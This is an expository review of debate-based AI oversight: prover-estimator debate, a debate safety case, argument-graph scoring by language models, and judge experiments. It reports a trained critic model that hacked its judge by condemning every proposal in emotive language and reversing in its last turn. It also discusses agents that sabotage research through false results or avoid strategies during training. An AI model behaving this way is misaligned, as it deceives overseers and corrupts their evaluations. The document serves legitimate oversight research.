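One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could judge at every step. An honest debater can then win without solving an intractable problem. The drawback is that the argument is long, since a debater who has written a large program must document how and why every piece of it works.

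Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep recursion but change the critic's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the version of July 2026, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question with yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
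2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She divides the claim into subclaims. A fixed procedure computes whether the claim is true from which subclaims are true.
4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities and applies the fixed procedure, which returns 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is proportional to this result minus Bob's probability for the claim. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" earns nothing.
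6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
7. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 5 tests whether his estimates are consistent. If he gives a claim a probability of 20 percent but his estimates for the subclaims imply 60 percent, Alice can say "too low" and gain 0.4 on average, before scaling. The possible rewards grow by a constant factor each round, so a late success can outweigh earlier losses.

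Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows from a primality test that it isn't and estimates 0 percent, so Alice misses the starting reward. She then makes her two claims about factors below and above X. Bob's estimates are in the right-hand column of the table, with 50 percent for each case where only one claim is true. The fixed procedure requires both claims to be true, so it always returns 0, which agrees with Bob's first estimate and earns Alice nothing. She then picks one of the claims and divides its range again, and the process repeats.

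Eventually they reach a range narrow enough for the judge to check. Suppose Bob says there is a 99.9 percent chance that it contains no factor. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.001 when there is no factor and loses 0.999 when there is one. Unless she can tell which range contains the factor, her gains and losses cancel out on average.

Bob has given reply (f), and he doesn't lose for being unable to say more. In earlier recursive debates, the critic had to find the flaw in the argument, but in prover-estimator debate Alice has to find the flaw in Bob's doubts, and Bob wins if neither of them finds one. A programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function is in Alice's position. A reviewer can reasonably expect bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer, who doesn't know where they are either, can't show that any particular doubt is excessive.

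### The stability assumption

A critic could also abuse this freedom by expressing small doubts about every part of a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call ρ-stability. Suppose Bob's answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the resulting answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are combined.

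For example, suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies show that a drug works, and eight of them do. Being wrong about two of the eight is enough to lose the majority. If the errors are spread evenly across the eight, the majority can be lost every time even though each study is wrong only a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead depends on twelve steps all being correct, one error at a time is enough, and ρ is 12.

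The scoring uses ρ to set the rewards. With ρ = 4 and one division into subclaims, the starting reward is 1/16, the reward for exposing an inconsistency is at most 1/4, and the reward in the last round is at most 1. If Alice is right about the twelve studies and Bob is honest, she earns 1/16. If Bob insists that there is no majority, he has two options:

- He can be truthful about the individual studies. His estimates are then inconsistent, and Alice earns 1/4.
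- He can keep his estimates consistent, but then he has to give at least one of the eight good studies a 25 percent chance of being bad. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms that it is good, and she again earns at least 1/4.

Bob therefore loses at least four times as much by lying as by being honest. A bare rejection won automatically in Dung's framework and in ASPIC+, but here Bob incurs a penalty for an unfounded doubt.

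A false objection carries only a small penalty if the argument is unstable. Suppose Alice has a correct proof of 100 steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and is equally likely to be any of them. His estimates are consistent, and when Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she earns only 1/100. Over several rounds, the reward for telling the truth becomes too small to guide training. Bob's objection is false, but his estimates are the same as those of an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish the correct argument from the obfuscated one, and it favours rejecting both over accepting both.

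### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of times that the debaters divide a claim, and q the number of subclaims each time. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is. If these conditions fail for a small share of questions, the guarantee may fail for up to twice the larger such share.
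- **Soundness.** Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

If Alice is right about 60 percent of the questions, she therefore earns at most about 60 percent of what she could earn by always being right. The soundness part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol useless but doesn't make a false answer profitable. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still score a particular debate wrongly.

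A second theorem covers the case where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If neither can then improve much, and Alice's arguments nearly always meet the two conditions, she answers almost all questions correctly.

Stability also determines how much checking the protocol saves. If Bob had to guess which subclaim to dispute, training would need about qᵈ debates to expose a flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρᵈ. With twelve subclaims at each of five divisions, guessing would take about 248,832 debates, while prover-estimator debate would take about 1,024 if ρ is 4. For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ equals q, so the protocol saves no debates.

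The paper describes Bob as needing only slightly more computation than Alice, but this depends on q. The bound on his size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, because he has to estimate every combination of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The paper therefore assumes that q is a small constant. This assumption is in tension with stability, since arguments are most stable when they rest on many pieces of evidence. The proof also constructs Bob by correcting his estimates against the true answers, which are infeasible to compute. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

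The original version of June 2025 had an error in the main theorem. That version defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the previous ones, while the revised version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake and became co-authors.

### Doubting an inference

Bob assigns probabilities to claims and subclaims but not to the step between them, which is part of the fixed procedure. Suppose he knows that Clara leaves her light on when she goes out, and he assigns a probability of 50 percent to the claim that she is at home. Alice says this is too low and offers two subclaims, that light is coming from Clara's window and that most people switch off their lights when they go out. Both are true, so Bob assigns a probability of 99 percent to both holding. If the procedure counts the claim as true whenever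 both subclaims are true, Alice gains 0.49 on average, before scaling, even though all of Bob's estimates were reasonable.

The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the procedure always derives the right answer from correct subclaims. ASPIC+ makes a similar assumption about strict rules. The protocol therefore doesn't solve the problem of true claims with a misleading implication, which Barnes and Christiano had added a question to every round to address.

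Alice could list the inference as a third subclaim, "a light at her window tonight shows that Clara is at home". Bob can give it a low probability, but he can't give his reason, so replies (c) and (d) become the same low number. If Alice picks this subclaim for the next round, she also decides how to divide it, and the judge hears about Clara's habit only if Alice mentions it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the original debate proposal.

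Reply (e), "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it", does even worse. Bob would give the claim a high probability and the third subclaim a low one. If the procedure requires all three subclaims, his estimates are inconsistent, and Alice gains by saying that his probability for the claim is too high.

In the protocol of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the human judge has a larger role, deciding in every round whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his estimate for the claim. A judge who knows that a light is weak evidence could accept estimates of 99 percent for the light and 50 percent for Clara being at home. But the debaters still can't argue about the inference, so the judge has to assess it without their help.

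### Objections and replies

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. One can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to stay safe without losing the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed with her.

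Barnes also objected that the stability assumption excludes proofs and any other argument in which errors accumulate. The revised definition allows such arguments, but the protocol is no better for them than random checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

How often evidence is good enough is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because the majority can be right even when some are wrong. But somebody has to judge whether the pieces are independent. For example, the light in Clara's window, music from upstairs and a bicycle outside may not be independent signs that she is at home, because a house-sitter would explain all three.

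A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes equally capable debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob might also be allowed to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee fails. This is a serious restriction, because Bob's doubts don't hurt a dishonest Alice who can tell which of them are misplaced.

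Charlie Steiner suggested that human judges may be systematically biased, for instance towards positive-sounding claims. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate to a subclaim that the judge will get wrong. Irving called this a big issue. He added that many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, where people "love to be optimistic" that new ideas will work.

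### The safety case sketch

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then returns something like a research paper.

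The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training keeps it that way while it is in use.
4. The few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster in this setting.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an impractically long process in which a human judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single path through them, and they regard obfuscated arguments as the main reason it might not. The protocol can avoid obfuscated arguments only approximately, so the case also has to show that small errors would not change the answers. They were not sure how to support this and left the evidence for it blank. Where an argument is unstable, they expect the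 protocol to return no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

They also acknowledge other gaps. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. No one knows how to guarantee that a model hasn't avoided certain strategies during training to stop training from reinforcing them. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

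The safety case is itself an argument in which every step must hold, so small doubts about its four claims add up. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. This would make the overall argument more stable in roughly the sense that the protocol requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules may still disclose information they should not.

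### Training results in 2026

Experiments with ordinary debate show why unexplained rejections should be penalized. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes training in which one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model judged. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer format, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

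The researchers blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. One remedy they propose is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. Prover-estimator debate has a penalty of this kind, since Alice gets a reward for finding a claim that Bob doubts too much. Bob also communicates only in probabilities, so he can't sway the judge with strong language.

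Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training models with prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model replaced the human judge, and they trained the estimator directly to match its verdicts on the subclaims. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

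Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60 percent and its probabilities did not reliably improve, while the prover hardly changed its behaviour and earned rewards near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50 percent.

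Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and not merely to scale. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the largest model had eight billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, and they list model size among the likely causes. They also say that the results do not refute the protocol. The debates were too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments, and no test measured whether the estimator could resist one. They recommend training an estimator to give reliable probabilities on clear, well-formed subclaims before testing it on long arguments with a hidden flaw.

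## Scoring language-model debates with argument graphs

Prover-estimator debate uses a fixed procedure to determine from a claim's subclaims whether the claim is true. Another line of research takes a similar approach to ordinary arguments for and against a claim. A language model writes the arguments and scores each one, and a formula turns the scores into a verdict. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which is not possible when a person or a model reaches a verdict by reading the debate.

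### The scoring rule

In a quantitative bipolar graph, points represent arguments, and two kinds of arrow represent attacks and supports. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1 for how good it seems before anyone responds to it. Its final score depends on that starting score and on the final scores of the arguments that attack or support it.

Many of these systems use a rule called DF-QuAD. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it for comparing decision options, because an earlier rule could make scores jump abruptly. It has two steps:

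1. Combine the final scores v₁, …, vₙ of a point's attackers into one number, a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ). Combine the supporters' scores into a number s in the same way. If there are no attackers, a is 0, and if there are no supporters, s is 0.
2. Let v be the point's starting score. If s is at least as large as a, the final score is v + (1 − v) × (s − a). Otherwise it is v − v × (a − s).

For a point that starts at 0.5, both formulas reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a), as Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*. Suppose the claim that Clara is at home starts at 0.5, the light from her window, with a score of 0.8, supports it, and nothing attacks it. Its final score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

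### Argumentative language models

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to decide whether claims are true. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, making seven points in total, including the claim. The model then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final score. The verdict is "true" if that score is above 0.5.

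One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were controversial, scored 0.85, and the attacking argument scored 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so its initial score must have been about 0.71. The attacking argument begins with the lack of access to precise historical records, which seems to be a reason to suspend judgement rather than to think that Spain never banned the books. Apothéloz's notation distinguishes these two kinds of reason, but this kind of graph has only one kind of attack.

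Freedman and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of 500 claims. Argument graphs were about as accurate as having the models answer directly or reason step by step. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time when it answered directly and 83 percent with the best version of the graph. But that version used the model's own estimate as the claim's starting score. When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to 74 to 76 percent. The arguments and their scores were therefore less informative than the model's initial estimate.

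The main benefit is that users can see how the verdict was reached and change it. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score. In one of their examples, a user notices fallacious reasoning in an argument against a true claim and corrects the verdict by lowering the argument's starting score from 0.9 to 0.5. Lowering the score is a way to reject an argument without denying its reason. It also works for reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", because the user doesn't have to say which part is at fault.

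### Where to put an objection to the inference

Suppose the critic gives reply (c), "She leaves the light on when she goes out", and it scores 0.9. An attack in these graphs has to target a point, so the reply can attack either the light or the claim. The last row of the table shows what should happen if the reply completely removes the light's support and does nothing else. The last column adds a bicycle outside, with a score of 0.6, as a second sign that Clara is at home.

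| Target of reply (c) | Light | Claim | Claim with the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| The light | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The claim | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Only the link between them | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Attacking the light gives the claim nearly the right score but gives the light the wrong one, since nobody has disputed the light. The scores are the same as for reply (a), "That is not her window", if that reply also scores 0.9.

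Attacking the claim leaves the light's support unchanged but treats Clara's habit as evidence that she is out. The claim's score of 0.45 stays close to 0.5 only because the light and the habit nearly cancel out. If nobody had mentioned the light, the habit would reduce the score from 0.5 to 0.05, although the habit alone is no evidence that Clara is out. The attack also cancels most of the support from the bicycle, which has nothing to do with the habit.

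Some systems allow only this second option. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a successor to Freedman and colleagues' system. The successor trains a model to write and score the arguments, and it can also return the verdict "uncertain". It allows any number of arguments for and against the claim, but no arguments about those arguments, so reply (c) has to attack the claim. With the scores above, the system might well return "uncertain", the correct verdict, but if the argument about the light had scored 0.3, the claim's score would fall to 0.2.

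Scores do improve the treatment of reply (d), "A light is no reason to think she is at home", which no longer wins automatically. If the model gives it a score of 0.2 because it offers no ground, it lowers the score of the argument from the light only to 0.64 and that of the claim only to 0.82. An argument from a red scarf should also score close to 0 from the start, so nobody has to explain what is wrong with it.

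### When a point stands for a whole argument

A defender of these graphs can reply that the point stands for the whole argument that Clara is at home because there is light from her window, not for the light itself, and that 0.08 is a fair score for that argument once the critic has spoken. In their prompt, Freedman and colleagues ask the model for a single number that covers both how true an argument is and how well it supports or refutes its target, which favors this reading. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), which extracts such graphs from debates, likewise interprets a score of 0 as total rejection of an argument, not as the falsity of its reason.

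This is a good defence of the claim's score. Whether the objection weakens the light or the link, the light contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, so the claim ends at 0.54.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports an experiment in which a system predicted which side of a debate would win over more of the audience. In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, two arguments against the winning side relied on emotional anecdotes. The language model generated objections that such anecdotes might only reinforce existing opposition rather than convert undecided voters. These objections dispute the inference drawn from the anecdotes rather than the anecdotes themselves. The graph recorded them as attacks on the two arguments. Including these attacks raised the score for the correct prediction from 0.49 to 0.53, enough to change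 the verdict.

But on this reading, no score in the graph represents whether the light is on. Suppose somebody else uses the light to argue that Clara is wasting electricity. If both arguments share one point, the critic's remark about her habit also undermines the electricity argument, which it should strengthen. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by requiring every point to have exactly one path to the main claim. The light then has to appear as two points, one for each argument, and a critic who shows that the window belongs to a neighbour has to attack both. The graph doesn't record that the two points depend on the same fact.

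The explanation also becomes ambiguous. A user who sees that the argument from the light has fallen to 0.08 can't tell from the score whether to check which window is Clara's or ask about Clara's habits. The user could find out by reading the objection, but the computation doesn't use its text.

This matters for experiments that treat the scores as the right answer. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) took debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and a debating website, removed the attack and support links, and asked four language models to rank the arguments by strength. They compared the rankings with scores from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with every argument starting at 0.5. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For the website's debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 when the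 models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step. For the play, it rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. Their rankings also depended on the order of the conversation, which is a real weakness. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing which attacked or supported which, one model's correlation on the play fell from 0.35 to 0.17 with the same worked examples. The low correlations themselves are harder to interpret. A model would lose marks for ranking the light highly because nobody had denied it, or for noticing that an argument was silly from the start.

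### Writing down the rule

One remedy in earlier formal systems was to write the unstated rule as a second premise. Language models can help with this. According to *GroundWork* (2026), they can sort an argumentative text into claims, grounds, warrants (the general rules that link grounds to claims) and rebuttals, and reconstruct parts the text leaves out.

The remedy fails under DF-QuAD. Suppose the light and the rule "when there is light, Clara is usually at home" each support the claim with a score of 0.8. Together they raise the claim's score to 0.98. If the critic's objection reduces the rule's score to 0.08, the claim's score falls only to 0.91, slightly more than the light alone would give it. The formula treats the rule and the light as independent pieces of evidence, but neither supports the claim without the other.

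A structured system avoids this by keeping the parts of an argument together. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends numerical scores to a formalism in which arguments rest on explicit assumptions and every attack targets an assumption. If the speaker's argument assumes that tonight's light is a normal sign of Clara's presence, reply (c) can attack that assumption without disputing the light itself.

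### Weights on the links

A smaller change is to give each arrow its own weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the supporter's or attacker's score by it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) interpret a point's starting score as prior belief in it and an arrow's weight as its relevance. They prove that an arrow with weight 0 has no effect. So if the arrow from the light is given weight 0, the claim returns to 0.5 and the light stays at 0.8, as in the last row of the table.

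Unlike undercutting in ASPIC+, weights can also represent partial objections. If Clara leaves the light on only half the times she goes out, a weight of 0.36 gives the claim the right score, 0.64.

Han and colleagues' system scores arguments and links separately. A language model writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker in a debate, and another model, which specialises in choosing between fixed options, provides the claim's starting score. Han and colleagues tested the system on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six collections of debates.

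| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method, two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
| A language model answering directly | 74.4% |
| Han and colleagues' method with one joint score per argument | 76.7% |
| The specialised model answering directly | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' full method | 78.4% |

Scoring the links separately improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which is modest evidence that the distinction is useful. A language model asked to decide from the same graph and scores was right 75.1 percent of the time, less often than the formula. However, the questions were mostly about outcomes, such as which side won a debate or a Supreme Court case, and a method that predicts winners well may give too much weight to bad arguments that persuade people. When the specialised model was already at least 80 percent confident, using the graph corrected 25 of its errors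 and introduced 33 new ones.

A weight is still only a number that a model or user enters. Yin and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weights until the claim reaches the score the user wants. That makes sense for their example of film recommendations, since how much the acting matters depends on the viewer's taste. But the strength of a light as evidence about Clara does not depend on what anyone wants to conclude. A critic should have to argue for lowering the weight of evidence, and others should be able to reply.

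### Attacks on support links

Several formalisms allow that. *An approach to abstract argumentation with recursive attack and support* (Cohen, Gottifredi and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of them, the Attack-Support Argumentation Framework, in which attacks and supports can target other attacks and supports as well as arguments. A critic can therefore aim reply (c) at the arrow from the light to the claim.

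This doesn't have the intended effect. Tang (2025), in *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems*, restates the framework's definitions, in which supports are "necessary". A claim falls if one of its supporters falls, but a claim without supporters can be accepted on its own. The habit defeats the arrow, and nothing attacks the light or the claim, so the grounded set contains the light, the habit and the claim that Clara is at home. The claim is now harder to defeat, because a critic can no longer defeat it by showing that the window is not hers.

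*Argumentation Frameworks with Recursive Attacks and Evidence-Based Supports* defines support in a way that suits this purpose better. Every argument needs a chain of supports that starts from arguments acceptable at first sight. If the light and the habit are such starting points, defeating the arrow leaves the claim without a chain. The light then stands and the claim is open, which is the correct verdict on reply (c).

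These two frameworks accept or reject arguments without scoring them. Tang adds scores between 0 and 1, but his supports are also necessary supports. *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2026) defines scores for graphs in which arguments can attack attacks, but it leaves out supports. In one of its examples, a discussion about replacing a washing machine, the remark that a repair website is unreliable attacks the relevance of one argument to another rather than any argument. The scoring is fast enough for large graphs, since a laptop took under 90 seconds to score each of the largest test graphs, which had 100,000 arguments and about 700,000 attacks.

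A suitable rule for Clara's case can combine two existing rules. Amgoud and colleagues quote a formula from a 2005 proposal by Barringer and colleagues, in which an attack with full weight and a score of 0.9 reduces its target from 1 to 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the target is the arrow from the light, Yin and colleagues' version of DF-QuAD then gives the claim a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.54. The light keeps its score of 0.8. Anyone who doubts that Clara has this habit can attack the objection and restore the arrow's weight.

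None of the language-model systems above does this. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* and the system of Han and colleagues both draw attacks and supports only between arguments. So does *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), although it comes close. It builds arguments from standard patterns of reasoning, each with critical questions that suggest attacks. For an argument from a sign, such as a light, a natural question is whether something else could have produced the sign. With this question, a model will often find reply (c), but the graph then records the answer as an attack on the argument.

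LLM-ASPIC+, a 2025 system, may be an exception, because ASPIC+ allows undercutting. Han and colleagues mention only that it extracts preferences between rules and computes a grounded set to guide a language model's final answer. Their own system already prompts a model to judge how well each argument supports its target. To let critics dispute that judgment, it would also have to prompt for reasons why an argument, even if true, does not support its target, and use those reasons to adjust the weight of the link.

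## How judges decide in debate experiments

The formulas that score argument graphs fix in advance how much an objection counts, but a debate judge has to decide this without a formula. Since 2023, several teams have measured how well people and language models do so. Most of these teams compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

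In October 2026, one paper reported that rhetorical tricks shift human judges' verdicts, and another reported that debate corrects judges' mistakes. Both findings can be true, because debate can help judges on average and still favour the side that argues more manipulatively.

### Tricks in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, two language models accused different suspects, one of them innocent. The models could interpret the story's facts as they liked but could not invent any. The judges were 369 people who each read one debate, without the story, and chose who they thought was guilty.

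Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in 64 of the 68 debates to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The rewritten side kept returning to its opening facts, padded its speeches, used jargon or reasoned fallaciously. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that side's speeches were rewritten, and 49.7 percent when the other side's were. The 8.6-point average is half that difference. In the unaltered debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 percent of the time, so compared with plain argument, the tricks appeared to help second speakers but not first speakers. This comparison is rough because only 72 people judged unaltered debates. The tricks were also preselected, since a rewritten debate stayed in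 the study only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

The debates with fallacies come closest to testing bad inferences. The shift in those debates was 7.1 points, but with 76 judges the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so there may be no effect. Liu and colleagues also kept the other side's speeches unchanged from the unaltered debate, so the opponent could not answer the fallacy. The result therefore concerns whether judges notice bad reasoning unaided, and doesn't show whether a critic could have pointed it out to them. Some of the fallacies on their list are also not bad inferences. A straw man misreports the opponent's position, and an argument that begs the question has a conclusion that follows from its premise.

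Few judges noticed the fallacies. When asked afterwards, 18 of the 76 correctly named the side that used them as the more biased one, and six identified the kind of bias. Of the 242 judges across all the debates who explained their verdicts in usable comments, 21 mentioned a flaw in someone's reasoning.

In one of the stories, about a stolen diamond necklace, many judges noted a colonel's large pockets and inferred that he could have hidden the necklace. Large pockets hardly make a theft likely, and these judges overlooked the heel marks, which were the important physical clue. Judges of this story who relied on physical evidence were right 85 percent of the time, and the others 25 percent. In another story, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so relying on it doesn't always help.

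Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story was tested in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 percent between stories, so the difference may only mean that the stories with the accuser second were harder.

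### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In the other October paper, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate in three short turns each. One debate was about American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A person who believes that no such aircraft ever existed will probably also accept a false account of that policy. The participants chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

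The rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent probably overstates the effect of debate, because that group started unusually low. The consultancy group started at 51.3 percent and ended at 48.8, so the two groups finished about nine points apart. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Its accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as the first group's, though with these numbers the similarity could still be due to chance.

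People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Three quarters of those who were at least 85 percent confident were right. Combining the votes of several judges raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

The AI judges' results varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 (a drop that could be due to chance), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. These models mostly knew the answers already, so debate had less to correct than with people. To imitate mistaken people, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1. A model that keeps an assigned belief may simply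 be following instructions. The experiment shows that automated judges are unreliable in this set-up, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh arguments worse than people do.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs and half were sceptics. They assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, which argued from reference sources and cited them, and the judges could question them.

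Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. Much of debate's advantage came from judges abandoning correct answers less often. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

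AI judges did well in this study. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time as an ordinary judge and 78.5 percent when it had a participant's profile and the debaters knew that profile. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Carro and colleagues. The two studies used different models, topics and sources, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Rahman and colleagues also had two language models look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models found conflicting evidence in about 67 percent of debates, alternative explanations in 23 to 27 percent, and accusations of inconsistency or fallacy in 7 to 8 percent. These figures are the closest these studies come to counting the different kinds of attack, but the categories don't match those kinds. Conflicting evidence can contradict a reason or a claim, and an alternative explanation can undercut, as when the critic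 explains the light by Clara's habit. The counts also don't show which strategy changed anyone's mind.

### Hidden stories and visible problems

In the first modern experiments, the judge lacked the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Many of the debaters were on New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted each genuine quotation. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, so debate brought no benefit over consultancy.

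They then classified the causes of the wrong verdicts. In 46 percent of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument. Their categories do not include a bad inference from an accurate quotation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank in later experiments where the judge could read the passage. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, which is useful but doesn't show that the judge reasoned better.

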